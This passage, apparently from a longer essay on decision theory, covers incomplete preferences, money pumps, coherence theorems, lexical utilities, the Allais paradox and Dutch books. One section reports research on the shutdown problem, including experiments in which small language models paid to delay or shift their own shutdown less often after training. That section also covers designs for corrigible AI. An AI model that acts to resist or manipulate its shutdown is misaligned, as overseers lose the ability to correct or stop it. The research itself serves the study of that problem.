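In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes an agent that can have either a Fabergé egg (A) or its long-lost wedding album (B), and prefers neither to the other. To find out whether it is indifferent, we make one option slightly better. Let A+ be the egg plus a dollar, which the agent prefers to the egg alone. If it were indifferent between the egg and the album, it would have to prefer A+ to the album:

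A+ ≻ A and A ∼ B together imply A+ ≻ B.

If the extra dollar does not make the agent prefer the option it was added to, the agent has a preferential gap. By contrast, an agent choosing between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills is indifferent, because one more bill in either pot would make it prefer that pot.

The inference relies on transitivity, so it can go wrong for the coffee drinker from the discussion of money pumps. The drinker prefers three lumps of sugar to one and has no preference between two lumps and either of the others, which is the same pattern as with the egg and the album. But the drinker cannot taste the difference one lump makes, so a tiny payment would decide between one lump and two. A dollar, by contrast, does not decide between the egg and the album. A careful tester should therefore try several kinds of improvement, including money.

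A gap might also exist because the agent hasn't finished thinking. One commenter on Thornley's essay expected a capable AI to work out which of two unranked options it valued more, at least when the stakes were high. Some gaps would surely close this way, but the objection holds only if there is always an answer to find, which defenders of gaps deny. Another commenter suggested ways an AI system could end up with gaps: ranking everything might take too much computation, the system might have learned its values from people whose own preferences are incomplete, or its developers might have trained it to take a default option in unfamiliar situations.

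### Why a forced choice is not enough

Poole and Mackworth defended completeness on the grounds that an agent must act, and by acting shows a preference. An agent with a gap also acts, however. It may toss a coin or take whichever option comes first on the list. The two kinds of agent differ only when the tester asks further questions:

| Choice offered | Indifferent between A and B | Gap between A and B |
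|---|---|---|
| A or B | Either | Either |
| A+ or A | A+ | A+ |
| A+ or B | A+ | Possibly either |
| A or B+ | B+ | Possibly either |

A tester who asks only about A and B gets the same answers from both agents, however often the tester repeats the question. Even a steady answer is weak evidence that an agent ranks the options, since an agent with a gap could always name the first one. This makes it harder to score language models on completeness.

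### Several utility functions in place of one

Aumann kept a single utility function but required only that it give X a higher expected utility than Y whenever the agent prefers X to Y. A higher expected utility doesn't imply a preference, so the function alone doesn't determine which pairs of options the agent leaves unranked. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok later solved this problem by using a set of functions. The agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when every function in the set gives X at least as high an expected utility as Y. The preference is strict if at least one function gives X a higher expected utility. If every function gives X and Y equal expected utility, the agent is indifferent. If some functions give X the higher expected utility and others give Y the higher, the agent leaves the two unranked.

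Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, supply a convenient example. John and David have to choose a pizza together, and each has his own utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

We can treat the pair as one agent. It prefers pepperoni to mushroom because John and David both score pepperoni higher. It has a gap between anchovy and mushroom, since David scores anchovy higher and John scores mushroom higher, and a gap between anchovy and pepperoni for the same reason. This is the small-improvement pattern, with pepperoni as the improved version of mushroom. No single utility function fits it. If both gaps were ties, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, so those two would have equal utility, but the agent prefers pepperoni. The two columns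 could also stand for one eater's concerns for taste and health.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility by matching each outcome with a single lottery [p: best, 1−p: worst]. In this example, their method gives a range of values for p instead of one. The best outcome is sausage and the worst is cheese, so the lottery has an expected utility of 4p for both David and John. Anchovy has a utility of 3 for David and 1 for John. The pair therefore prefers the lottery to anchovy when p is at least 0.75, and prefers anchovy when p is at most 0.25. Between those values the two options are unranked, and a small change in p usually leaves them unranked.

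Gaps in an agent's preferences raise a difficulty about gambles that complete preferences do not. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which the album, and someone then puts a dollar in the right-hand box. If the coin landed heads, the choice is between the egg and the album plus a dollar. If it landed tails, the choice is between the album and the egg plus a dollar. The agent has no preference in either case, so it might seem reasonable not to care which box one takes. Yet both boxes give an even chance of egg or album, and only the right-hand one has an extra dollar. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent must prefer the box with the dollar. The same conclusion follows if the agent's preferences are represented by a set of utility functions that all assign positive value to the dollar, because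 the right-hand box then has the higher expected utility on every function.

### The pump against incomplete preferences

In 1997 the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences, and Gustafsson later developed it. It needs an option A, a slightly worse version A⁻, and an option B that the agent doesn't rank against either. The pizzas are an example. Suppose an agent has the pair's preferences but will accept any swap for something it doesn't rank lower.

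1. The agent holds pepperoni (A). A trader offers anchovy (B) for it. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept.
2. The trader offers mushroom (A⁻) for the anchovy. Again the agent has no preference, so it may accept.

The agent now holds mushroom but could have kept pepperoni, which scores higher on both utility functions. It has followed a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none.

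This money pump is weaker than the one against cycles because it shows only that the agent may make the trades. An agent with cyclic preferences wants each trade, but an agent with a gap merely has nothing against them and could decline the second without going against any preference. Thornley turns this into a general rule that an agent should never choose an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. When the agent swapped pepperoni for anchovy, it turned down pepperoni. It ranks mushroom below pepperoni, so it refuses to swap the anchovy for mushroom.

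Thornley argues that even in more complicated cases the rule can't force the agent to act against a preference, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from the end. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule forbids B, because the agent prefers A to B. This would be a problem only if the agent preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer A to C, so everything reachable after giving up A was worse than A. An agent that saw this coming would have kept A and never faced the choice between B and C.

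As first stated, the rule was too strict about gambles. An agent might turn down $10 for a 90% chance of $100, lose, and then be offered $9. The original rule would make it refuse the $9 because it had turned down $10. After a commenter raised a problem of this kind, Thornley amended the rule to apply only if no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned down the earlier option. The agent can now take the $9. It ends up with less than it could have had, but because of bad luck rather than a flaw in its preferences.

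### Choices that depend on history

Thornley's rule makes an agent's choice depend on its past. Two agents that hold anchovy pizza and are offered mushroom may choose differently because one of them used to have pepperoni. Gustafsson thinks this is a mistake, for the same reason that he rejects sticking to a plan in the cyclic case. In his view, accepting the mushroom cannot be irrational when the only alternative is anchovy. But the two swaps together are irrational, and he holds that an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice, so the first swap must be irrational. He concludes that an agent holding A is rationally required to keep it whenever the alternative is a later choice between A⁻ and B, and he uses this requirement to build a pump in which the agent has no acceptable option.

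Gustafsson's premise about history is less convincing here than in the cyclic case, where it had some force because an agent that stuck to its plan had to refuse something it wanted at that moment. The agent with a gap has no preference between anchovy and mushroom when the second offer arrives, so its memory settles only a choice that its preferences left open. People often use the past to settle such choices, as when they consider whose turn it is to choose the film. Thornley points out a further problem with using the premise to predict how AI will behave. The premise would have to become the claim that advanced systems will in fact ignore their past options, and a system that benefits from remembering them has no evident reason to do so.

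One of Thornley's critics asks whether an agent should use its storage for a list of rejected options, and doubts that the rule would work against opponents who control which options the agent gets. Another argues that an agent with a memory will appear to have complete preferences, because every past choice restricts later ones. Thornley partly accepts this. Once the agent has chosen A over B, it must act as if it preferred A to a worse version of B, but it may still lack a preference between A and an improved B. He grants that a wide enough variety of past choices would leave no visible gaps in the agent's preferences, but says that the agent might take a very long time to make that many different choices, or might never do so.

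### Thornley's claim about the theorems

Yudkowsky and others in AI safety have cited "coherence theorems", usually to claim that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximized expected utility. *There are no coherence theorems* reviews the candidate theorems and finds that none establishes this.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem connects the axioms with a utility function. It doesn't involve dominated strategies, so it can't show that violating an axiom leads to one. The same is true of Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, and of the Bolker-Jeffrey representation theorem. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Cox's theorem also concerns only degrees of belief.

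The last theorem is Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky recommended. It links avoiding dominated strategies with maximizing expected utility, but Thornley points out that it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it doesn't apply to an agent that leaves some options unranked. He traces the mistaken claim to Omohundro's 2007 paper, which overlooked completeness and so treated preferences without cycles as a full ranking.

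Some readers objected strongly. One compared the title to announcing that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem, the best known of them, can be questioned. This critic wrote that the coherence theorems are real and relevant to how coherent agents behave. The critic also denied that anyone believed the extreme claim that a very powerful AI must satisfy every axiom, since it is easy to imagine one that violates an axiom only in a trivial matter that never comes up.

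The objection to the title is fair, because "coherence theorem" can reasonably cover any theorem about what follows from consistent choice. But Thornley's reply on the substance is also right. He claims that an agent can fail to maximize expected utility without its preferences leading it to a dominated strategy in any possible situation, not just in the situations it happens to face. His counterexample is the agent that refuses the mushroom pizza, and a theorem about agents with complete preferences does not answer it.

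Another critic argued that decision theory deals only with outward behaviour, so an agent whose memory fills the gaps in its preferences counts as having complete preferences. Thornley replied with an example like one Bales uses, in which an agent pays to trade in a circle and may or may not be getting what it wants. To predict whether the agent will change its behaviour, we have to specify what its preferences are about, and once we do, we can also observe gaps in its preferences from the outside.

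### Whether agents gain by filling their gaps

Wentworth and Lorell make a more constructive case for completeness. They allow that an agent with gaps in its preferences may be safe from exploitation, but argue that it still misses improvements. In their setup, John and David accept a swap of pizza toppings only if both prefer the new one. They refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy because John objects, and anchovy for pepperoni because David objects. So they can be stuck with mushroom, even though making both swaps would get them pepperoni, which they both prefer to mushroom.

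The remedy is a contract in which John gives up his veto on the first exchange and David gives up his on the second. The pair then has a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Averaging their two utilities happens to give the same ranking.

Such a contract can be unfair if one kind of offer is more common than the other. Suppose that in ten evenings the pair typically gets two chances to exchange mushroom for anchovy and six to exchange anchovy for pepperoni. Exchanging mushroom for anchovy gains David 2 units of utility and costs John 1. Exchanging anchovy for pepperoni costs David 1 and gains John 2. If they accept every offer, then

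David: 2 × 2 − 6 × 1 = −2,

John: −2 × 1 + 6 × 2 = +10.

David would not sign the contract, so Wentworth and Lorell let chance decide whether each veto lapses. If David's lapses with a probability of one third, the pair accepts only two of the six anchovy offers on average, and each member gains 2 units. The amount of anchovy stays the same, and pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell claim that such an improvement is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and does not rank a third against either. If so, agents with such gaps in their preferences would have an incentive to fill them, by contract or by changing themselves.

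The paper lists several weaknesses in the argument. John and David think ahead when they sign but not when they trade, which is odd, although it might fit a system whose designer thinks ahead for it. If they consider later offers when they trade, the value of each pizza depends on how much time is left. And if they disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no probabilities that both accept.

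In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replies that the post considers only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, the shortsighted veto. An agent that foresaw both offers could take the anchovy in order to get the pepperoni, without needing a contract. Petersen (2023) develops this idea formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He wants an agent that never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, builds on a rule of Bradley's and applies to whole plans, whereas the veto applies to single swaps. At each point the agent picks a plan that is still acceptable and that it had no reason to reject earlier. Petersen proves that, under certain conditions, such an agent avoids both kinds of failure while its preferences stay incomplete. Over the ten evenings, it could see that a plan accepting the fair mix of swaps is better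 on both utility functions than refusing everything, without having to rank anchovy against pepperoni.

In a comment under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, one critic objects that the rule only moves the problem of trammelling to the beginning. Trammelling is the worry that an agent's own past choices will gradually force it to behave as if its preferences were complete, and the critic says that committing to a plan at the outset makes this happen all at once. The objection has a mathematical basis. In a finite problem where the agent may randomize, any plan that no other plan beats on both utility functions also maximizes some weighted average of them, so an observer who saw only that plan could describe the agent as an ordinary expected utility maximizer. But nothing fixes the weights in advance, and the agent may act on different weights in the next problem. Petersen therefore does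 answer the charge that gaps leave an agent worse off, but how much visible incompleteness survives depends on how many of the agent's decisions belong to one long plan.

### Gaps as a safety measure

Some AI safety researchers want agents to have preferential gaps because of the shutdown problem, which is how to design agents that do useful work without resisting being switched off. If an agent with complete preferences prefers a longer run to a shorter one, or the reverse, it has some reason to delay or hasten shutdown. If it is indifferent, any small improvement to one of the runs breaks the tie. A preferential gap can survive such an improvement. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories (courses of events that end in shutdown) of the same length. Such an agent would prefer a good report to a bad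 one if both took an hour, but would have no preference between an hour's work and two hours' work. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will maximize expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It would then have no reason to give up anything for a longer run. The proposal works only if the gaps last, and Wentworth and Lorell saw their own argument as a threat to it.

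After Thornley et al. (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, had tried the idea on very simple agents, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested it on larger ones. Their agents collected coins on a small grid, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The training reward penalized an agent for repeatedly choosing the same length. In the i-th run, a coin of value c earned

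λ^(a − (i−1)/k) × c/m,

where a is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected at that length. The constant λ was 0.9. If an agent has chosen the short run twice and there are two lengths, the multiplier on its third run is 0.9 for another short run and about 1.11 for a long one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing the length at random and then collecting as much as it can. On grids they had not seen before, the agents varied the length of their runs and collected 74% of what was available for the length they chose. Agents trained with an ordinary reward never varied the length and collected 64% to 67%.

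The team also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written tasks with four options. Two options were a better and a worse result from a short run, and the other two were a better and a worse result from a long run. Before training, Qwen chose the long runs with probability 0.995 and Llama with probability 0.789. After training, both probabilities were close to 0.5, and the models almost always chose the better result for whichever length they picked. Cullen and colleagues count an agent as lacking a preference when it chooses at random, but that definition alone doesn't distinguish unranked options from indifference. The main test always offered all four options together. A direct small-improvement test would offer only the better short result and the worse long one, and check whether the models still split their choices.

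A harder test came closer to shutdown resistance. In one prompt, a model writing a speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can spend effort to change those chances to 30% and 70%, but its scores then drop to 3 and 8. Paying raises the expected score from

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0

to

0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5,

so a model that maximized its expected score would pay. A model that ignored the chances of each length would refuse, because it does worse whenever shutdown comes. According to the fuller results in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, training cut Qwen's average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23, although the training prompts had contained no such gambles. Those are large reductions, but they leave a substantial chance that a model pays. Llama also became reluctant to affect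 the timing of shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid the subject. Both models are small, and picking a letter in a prompt is a long way from resisting shutdown in a real deployment.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks such training sacrifices too much performance. He imagines a grid where pressing the button lets the agent collect far more coins. However many coins are available, the trained agent presses it only about half the time, because it judges its work only against the best possible for the run length it chose. He compares the agent to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he hasn't paid his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Thorstad also doubts that the danger justifies the loss in performance, since an agent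 that cares about human wishes may treat a request to shut down as a reason to do so. Cullen and colleagues concede that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one. Thornley argues that his agents can be useful in the ordinary sense too, and Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by measuring how well such agents pursue their goals when run length is not held fixed.

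## The view that continuity and substitution may be broken

An agent can rank every pair of options without cycles and still not maximize expected utility. It may refuse to risk some outcome, however small the chance of it, which breaks continuity. Or it may judge a lottery as a whole, so that the value of one part depends on the others, which breaks substitution. Both violations have serious defenders, but the arguments for the two are quite different.

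### Refusing every chance of a catastrophe

An example in *Money-Pump Arguments* concerns someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and prefers either to sudden death. This person won't accept any chance of sudden death in order to get the second bar. This breaks continuity, because there is no probability p below 1 at which

[p: two bars, 1−p: death] ≻ one bar.

Even at p = 0.999999999 the single bar ranks higher.

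Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, make this pattern an axiom, which they call Safety First. Under this axiom, one outcome is critically unsafe, and a lottery with any chance of that outcome ranks below every lottery without it. If the agent prefers one safe option to another, Safety First contradicts continuity for the same reason as in the candy example.

### Lexical expected utility

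In 1954 Melvin Hausner worked out what remains of expected utility theory without continuity. Each outcome gets a list of utilities instead of a single number, and the agent calculates the expected value of each entry. It then compares lotteries the way a dictionary orders words, using the second entry only if the first entries are exactly equal, and so on down the list.

As Shakerinava and colleagues state the theorem, preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and substitution if and only if some list of this kind represents them. A list with one entry is the ordinary von Neumann-Morgenstern case. Nakamura notes that Hausner's own axioms allow infinitely many entries. In *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) prove a related result that also drops completeness, so an agent can have both preferential gaps and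 absolute priorities.

Suppose a maintenance agent looks after a hospital's computers. The first entry in its list is −1 if the agent destroys the only copy of the patient records and 0 otherwise. The second is the number of staff hours saved. A careful upgrade has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the records and saves 10 hours. A fast upgrade has a two-in-a-billion chance and saves 10,000 hours. The expected lists are

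careful: (−0.000000001, 10),

fast: (−0.000000002, 10,000).

The agent chooses the careful upgrade and would do so no matter how many hours the fast one saved. If both upgrades were equally risky, it would choose the fast one.

### The objection from tiny risks

Outside textbook problems, two options hardly ever carry exactly the same chance of a catastrophe. The chance if a server is restarted now may differ in the fifteenth decimal place from the chance if it is restarted a minute later. The maintenance agent would have to decide on that difference alone, so staff hours would almost never count. Gustafsson similarly objects that an agent that prefers one outcome to another by an infinite amount would pay any finite sum for an arbitrarily small increase in the chance of getting the better one, which seems to him fanatical.

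A defender can reply that if losing the records really is infinitely worse than losing any number of hours, it is sensible to give up any number of hours to make that loss less likely. Gustafsson concedes that infinite differences in preference may justify such behaviour, and he finds his own argument compelling only for agents that have no rationally permitted differences of this kind. He also mentions a rule, Stochastic Leximin, that violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms and never exposes the agent to a sure loss.

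The reply successfully defends the agent's rationality, but it doesn't make the agent useful. A designer might try to make staff hours affect the choice again by treating small differences in risk as ties, and Shakerinava and colleagues cite earlier planning algorithms that allow each objective some slack. Applying this rule to pairs of options can create a cycle. For example, three plans might have risks of 0, 0.6 and 1.2 in a million and save 1, 2 and 3 hours. If differences in risk of up to one in a million count as ties, the second plan beats the first on hours, the third beats the second on hours, and the first beats the third on safety.

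A fixed cap on risk avoids the cycle but violates substitution. Suppose the agent ranks every plan with a risk of catastrophe above one in a million below every plan within the cap. A plan with a risk of two in a million that saves 10 hours then ranks below a riskless plan that saves 5. If a fair coin decides between each plan and doing nothing, the riskier plan's risk falls to one in a million, which is within the cap. Its expected saving is 5 hours against 2.5, so the ranking reverses. Cycles and violations of substitution are easier to exploit than a violation of continuity. A designer who wants ordinary goods to affect the agent's choices would do better to assign the catastrophe a very large but finite negative utility.

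### AI systems with absolute prohibitions

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a design for corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. The system has five separate utilities, for deference, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and task success. Nayebi combines them "lexicographically by strict weight gaps" and bounds the task reward. If the weights are finite, the total is an ordinary utility function and the system satisfies continuity. Suppose the task reward runs from 0 to 1 and a safety violation subtracts 1,000. The system would then never accept a violation that was sure to happen in exchange for completing a task, but it would accept an extra one-in-10,000 chance of a violation, an expected loss of 0.1, to gain the full task reward.

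The AI company Anthropic takes another approach in its published guidance for its Claude models. For example, Claude must never give serious help to someone trying to build a biological weapon capable of mass casualties, whatever instructions or arguments it receives. If this rule were a preference about outcomes, it would violate continuity, because Claude would have to rank a refusal above any useful answer that carried the slightest chance of such help. Claude would then refuse most questions about biology.

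Anthropic avoids this result because its prohibitions restrict Claude's own actions, and apply only when Claude knows it would be doing the forbidden thing or thinks it quite likely. In less clear cases, Claude should weigh harms against benefits. Anthropic thinks some tasks may be too dangerous even if only one requester in a million could misuse them, but it makes that judgement for each task separately. An agent following this guidance can therefore accept a small enough chance of disaster for an ordinary benefit, as continuity requires.

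A limit on actions and a lexical preference also require different responses to other people's wrongdoing. An agent that ranked a biological attack below everything else would take any step that made one less likely. Claude's prohibitions only forbid it to assist in one. Anthropic acknowledges the unattractive consequence that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even to stop someone else's far more dangerous attack. The advantage is that the prohibitions can never conflict, because refusing to act satisfies all of them at once.

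### Why no finite set of choices can refute continuity

An observer who sees only choices can't tell an absolute prohibition from a very strong ordinary aversion. In the candy example, let two bars have a utility of 1, one bar 0 and death −K. An expected utility maximizer accepts the gamble when

p − (1−p)K > 0,

that is, when the chance of death is below 1/(K+1). If someone refuses at every risk down to one in a million, a K of 1,000,000 explains all the refusals. If they also refuse at one in a billion, a K of 1,000,000,000 does. However many questions the tester asks, one of them involves the smallest risk, and some finite K fits that answer and all the others.

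The maintenance agent's choices between upgrades work the same way. Any finite set of them has a smallest difference in risk and a largest difference in hours, so a large enough penalty for losing the records gives the same choices. Andrews makes the general point that continuity conditions "have no content for finite collections of options". A single acceptance can show that an agent will trade off three particular outcomes, but no series of refusals can show that it never would. A test that scores a language model on continuity therefore needs an assumption beyond the axiom, such as a limit on how bad the worst outcome can be. The system's design would be better evidence of an absolute prohibition, if its developers can show that it follows the rule they wrote.

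### The Allais choices

The best-known case against substitution comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, sets it out with a number drawn at random from 1 to 100. With the usual sums, the four lotteries are as follows:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
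| L2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| L4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because they would rather have a certain million than a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer L4 to L3, because both will probably pay nothing and L4 has a much bigger prize. No utility function fits these two preferences. Set u(nothing) = 0, and write u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. The preference for L1 gives

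u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁, so 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅.

The preference for L4 gives

0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁,

which contradicts it.

Within each pair, tickets 12–100 pay the same, so the lotteries differ only on tickets 1–11. On those tickets, the choice is between $1 million for certain (A) and a 10/11 chance of $5 million (B). If the agent prefers A to B, substitution requires it to prefer L1 and L3. If it prefers B, it must prefer L2 and L4, and if it is indifferent between A and B, it must be indifferent within both pairs. Gustafsson points out that the two Allais preferences violate the strict version of the axiom only if the agent also prefers A to B or B to A.

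*Risk and Rationality*, a review of Lara Buchak's book of the same name, lists three responses to the Allais choices: rejecting expected utility theory, calling the preferences irrational, and redescribing the choices so that they fit the theory. The blog essay *On The Independence Axiom* takes the first. It argues that tickets 12–100 guarantee the million in L1 but guarantee nothing in L3, and that an agent facing the whole lottery may care about the difference. It adds that several research programmes independently relaxed substitution, and treats this as evidence that the axiom is too strong. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because psychologists built cumulative prospect theory, one of the main examples, to describe how people choose, and people may choose irrationally.

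### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak, a philosopher, offers a theory on which the Allais choices are rational. Besides probabilities and utilities, the agent has a risk function r, which rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. Order a lottery's outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let pᵢ be the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

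The agent starts with what it is sure to get and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the chance of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Setting r(p) = p² makes the agent cautious, and setting r(p) = √p makes it risk-seeking, as *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains.

Let u(nothing) = 0, u($1 million) = 1, u($5 million) = 2 and r(p) = p². Then

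REU(L1) = 1,

REU(L2) = 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901,

REU(L3) = 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121,

REU(L4) = 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

The agent prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, as Allais's subjects do. With the same utilities, an expected utility maximizer would score L2 at 1.09 and choose it over L1.

The formula works because an outcome's weight depends on both its own probability and the agent's chance of doing better. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) describes this feature. Moving from L1 to L2 adds a 1% chance of nothing, which gets a weight of 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. Moving from L3 to L4 also raises the chance of nothing by one percentage point, but its weight rises by only 0.0021, from 0.9879 to 0.99.

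In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) answers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg's criticism of her treatment of the Allais choices. Her result depends on how much of the agent's life the calculation includes. Suppose the agent also owns a business that will add either 0 or 10 units of utility, with equal chances, whatever happens in the lottery. Its scores become 3.50 for L1, 3.54 for L2, 2.56 for L3 and 2.61 for L4. The agent now prefers L2 and L4, as an expected utility maximizer would, because L1 has lost the special advantage of a certain outcome. People with uncertain businesses still choose L1, so Buchak's theory explains their choice only if the calculation can leave out the rest of their lives.

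### The sequential argument for substitution

The case for calling the Allais choices irrational depends on splitting a lottery into stages. Suppose the agent with the scores above holds L1, and a trader explains the following scheme in advance:

```
Offer 1: pay a small fee to stop here?
├─ pay:    $1 million minus the fee, whatever the ticket
└─ refuse: the trader draws a ticket
           ├─ 12–100 (89%): $1 million
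           └─ 1–11 (11%):   Offer 2: swap the $1 million for
                            a 10/11 chance of $5 million?
                            ├─ keep: $1 million
                            └─ swap: $5 million or nothing
```

At Offer 2, the million scores 1 and the gamble scores (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so the agent would swap. Refusing Offer 1 therefore means choosing L2, which scores 0.9901. If the fee lowers utility by 0.005, paying it scores 0.995. The agent pays, although it could have kept the whole million by refusing both offers.

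Some people who make the Allais choices would rather keep the million at Offer 2. The trader can give these people L4 and offer to swap it for the certain million if the ticket is between 1 and 11, and they will pay to avoid that offer. Gustafsson also combines the two schemes with a coin toss, which exploits Allais choosers whatever they would do at the second stage.

According to *On The Independence Axiom*, the best form of the argument comes from Peter Hammond, who showed in 1988 that two principles together imply substitution. The first, dynamic consistency, requires an agent to carry out the plan it made. The second, consequentialism in Hammond's sense, says that a choice should depend only on what is still possible. Gustafsson used this second principle to argue against sticking to a plan. An agent that violates substitution must give up at least one of the two principles.

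Resolute choice, which Edward McClennen developed in 1990, gives up consequentialism. The agent decides at the start to refuse both offers, because that plan guarantees the full million, and keeps to the plan when Offer 2 arrives. The drawback is that the agent turns down a gamble it would take if it faced the same two options without a plan. *On The Independence Axiom* compares this to keeping any commitment that has become inconvenient.

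Gustafsson's objection to sticking to a plan also applies at Offer 2 if the agent refuses a gamble that it still prefers. If adopting the plan changed the agent's preferences, it avoided the loss only by giving up the preferences that the argument was meant to prove irrational. If the plan makes swapping impossible, the agent could bind itself at the start. The tree doesn't include that option, and a trader could charge for it. The objection that the agent acts against its preference is the least convincing here. The agent valued L1 because it guaranteed a million whichever ticket was drawn, and a policy of swapping on tickets 1–11 would have removed that guarantee from the start. This gives the agent some reason to keep the million, though that reason concerns tickets that can no longer come up.

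Under sophisticated choice, an agent instead uses backward induction to anticipate its later preferences, so it never makes a plan it will abandon. *On The Independence Axiom* counts such an agent as immune to money pumps but concedes that its plan may be dominated. In this tree, the dominated plan is the one that loses money. The sophisticated agent pays the fee because it foresees Offer 2. A resolute agent keeps the million but has to explain why its past plan should still count.

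### Counting disappointment

The remaining defence accepts substitution and denies that the Allais choices violate it. Getting nothing from L2, after giving up a certain million, may be worse than getting nothing from L4, where one expected nothing anyway. If so, the table lists two different outcomes as one. Let nothing have a utility of −d in L2, where d measures the disappointment, and 0 elsewhere. With u₁ = 1, the two preferences require

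1 > 0.10u₅ + 0.89 − 0.01d and 0.10u₅ > 0.11,

which hold together whenever u₅ > 1.1 and d > 10u₅ − 11. An ordinary expected utility maximizer can now make both Allais choices.

The disappointment required depends on how much the agent values the larger prize. If u₅ = 1.2, d must exceed 1, so the disappointment must be worse than missing out on a million when no certain million was on offer. If u₅ = 2, as in the example for Buchak's formula, d must exceed 9. Someone might feel that disappointed, but many people who make the Allais choices would probably deny that they do, and Buchak rejects the redescription as a general solution.

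Redescription is more convincing when the extra feature of the outcome is easy to identify. Gustafsson discusses Mark Machina's example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it directly to either. Substitution seems to forbid this preference, because a toss between two equally good outcomes should be as good as each of them. Gustafsson's rule for redescriptions counts Abigail getting the treat fairly and getting it unfairly as different outcomes, because the mother may rationally care about fairness. She can also give that reason before anyone asks her to choose. By contrast, redescribing a trading program's outcomes to include disappointment would explain nothing if the only sign of that disappointment was that the program had chosen L1 and L4.

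## The view that beliefs must be coherent and must guide choice

The Allais choices specify the chance of every prize, as does every lottery in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, so the theorem's four axioms place no condition on what an agent believes. The coding agent from earlier can rank every lottery as its utilities require and still be certain that code written on a Tuesday never fails. It can even be 60% confident that a patch will work and 50% confident that it won't. These beliefs do no harm while someone else supplies the odds, but when the agent has to pick a real patch, it has only its beliefs to rely on.

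Many philosophers and statisticians therefore require more of an agent. Its credences (degrees of belief, measured from 0 to 1) must fit together and guide its choices.

### Dutch books and de Finetti's theorem

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in rain tomorrow and 0.5 in no rain. A ticket that pays 1 if it rains is worth 0.60 to this agent, and a ticket that pays 1 if it stays dry is worth 0.50. A bookmaker who knows these two credences, but nothing about the weather, can sell the agent both tickets for 1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the agent gets back 1 and loses 0.10 whether or not it rains.

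The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 which credences allow a Dutch book. As Andrews states the theorem, no Dutch book exists against an agent's credences in a finite set of events if and only if some probability measure agrees with all of them. A probability measure assigns every event a number no lower than 0, assigns 1 to whatever must happen, and assigns "A or B" the sum of their probabilities when A and B can't both happen. The probabilities of rain and no rain must therefore add up to 1, but this agent's credences add up to 1.1.

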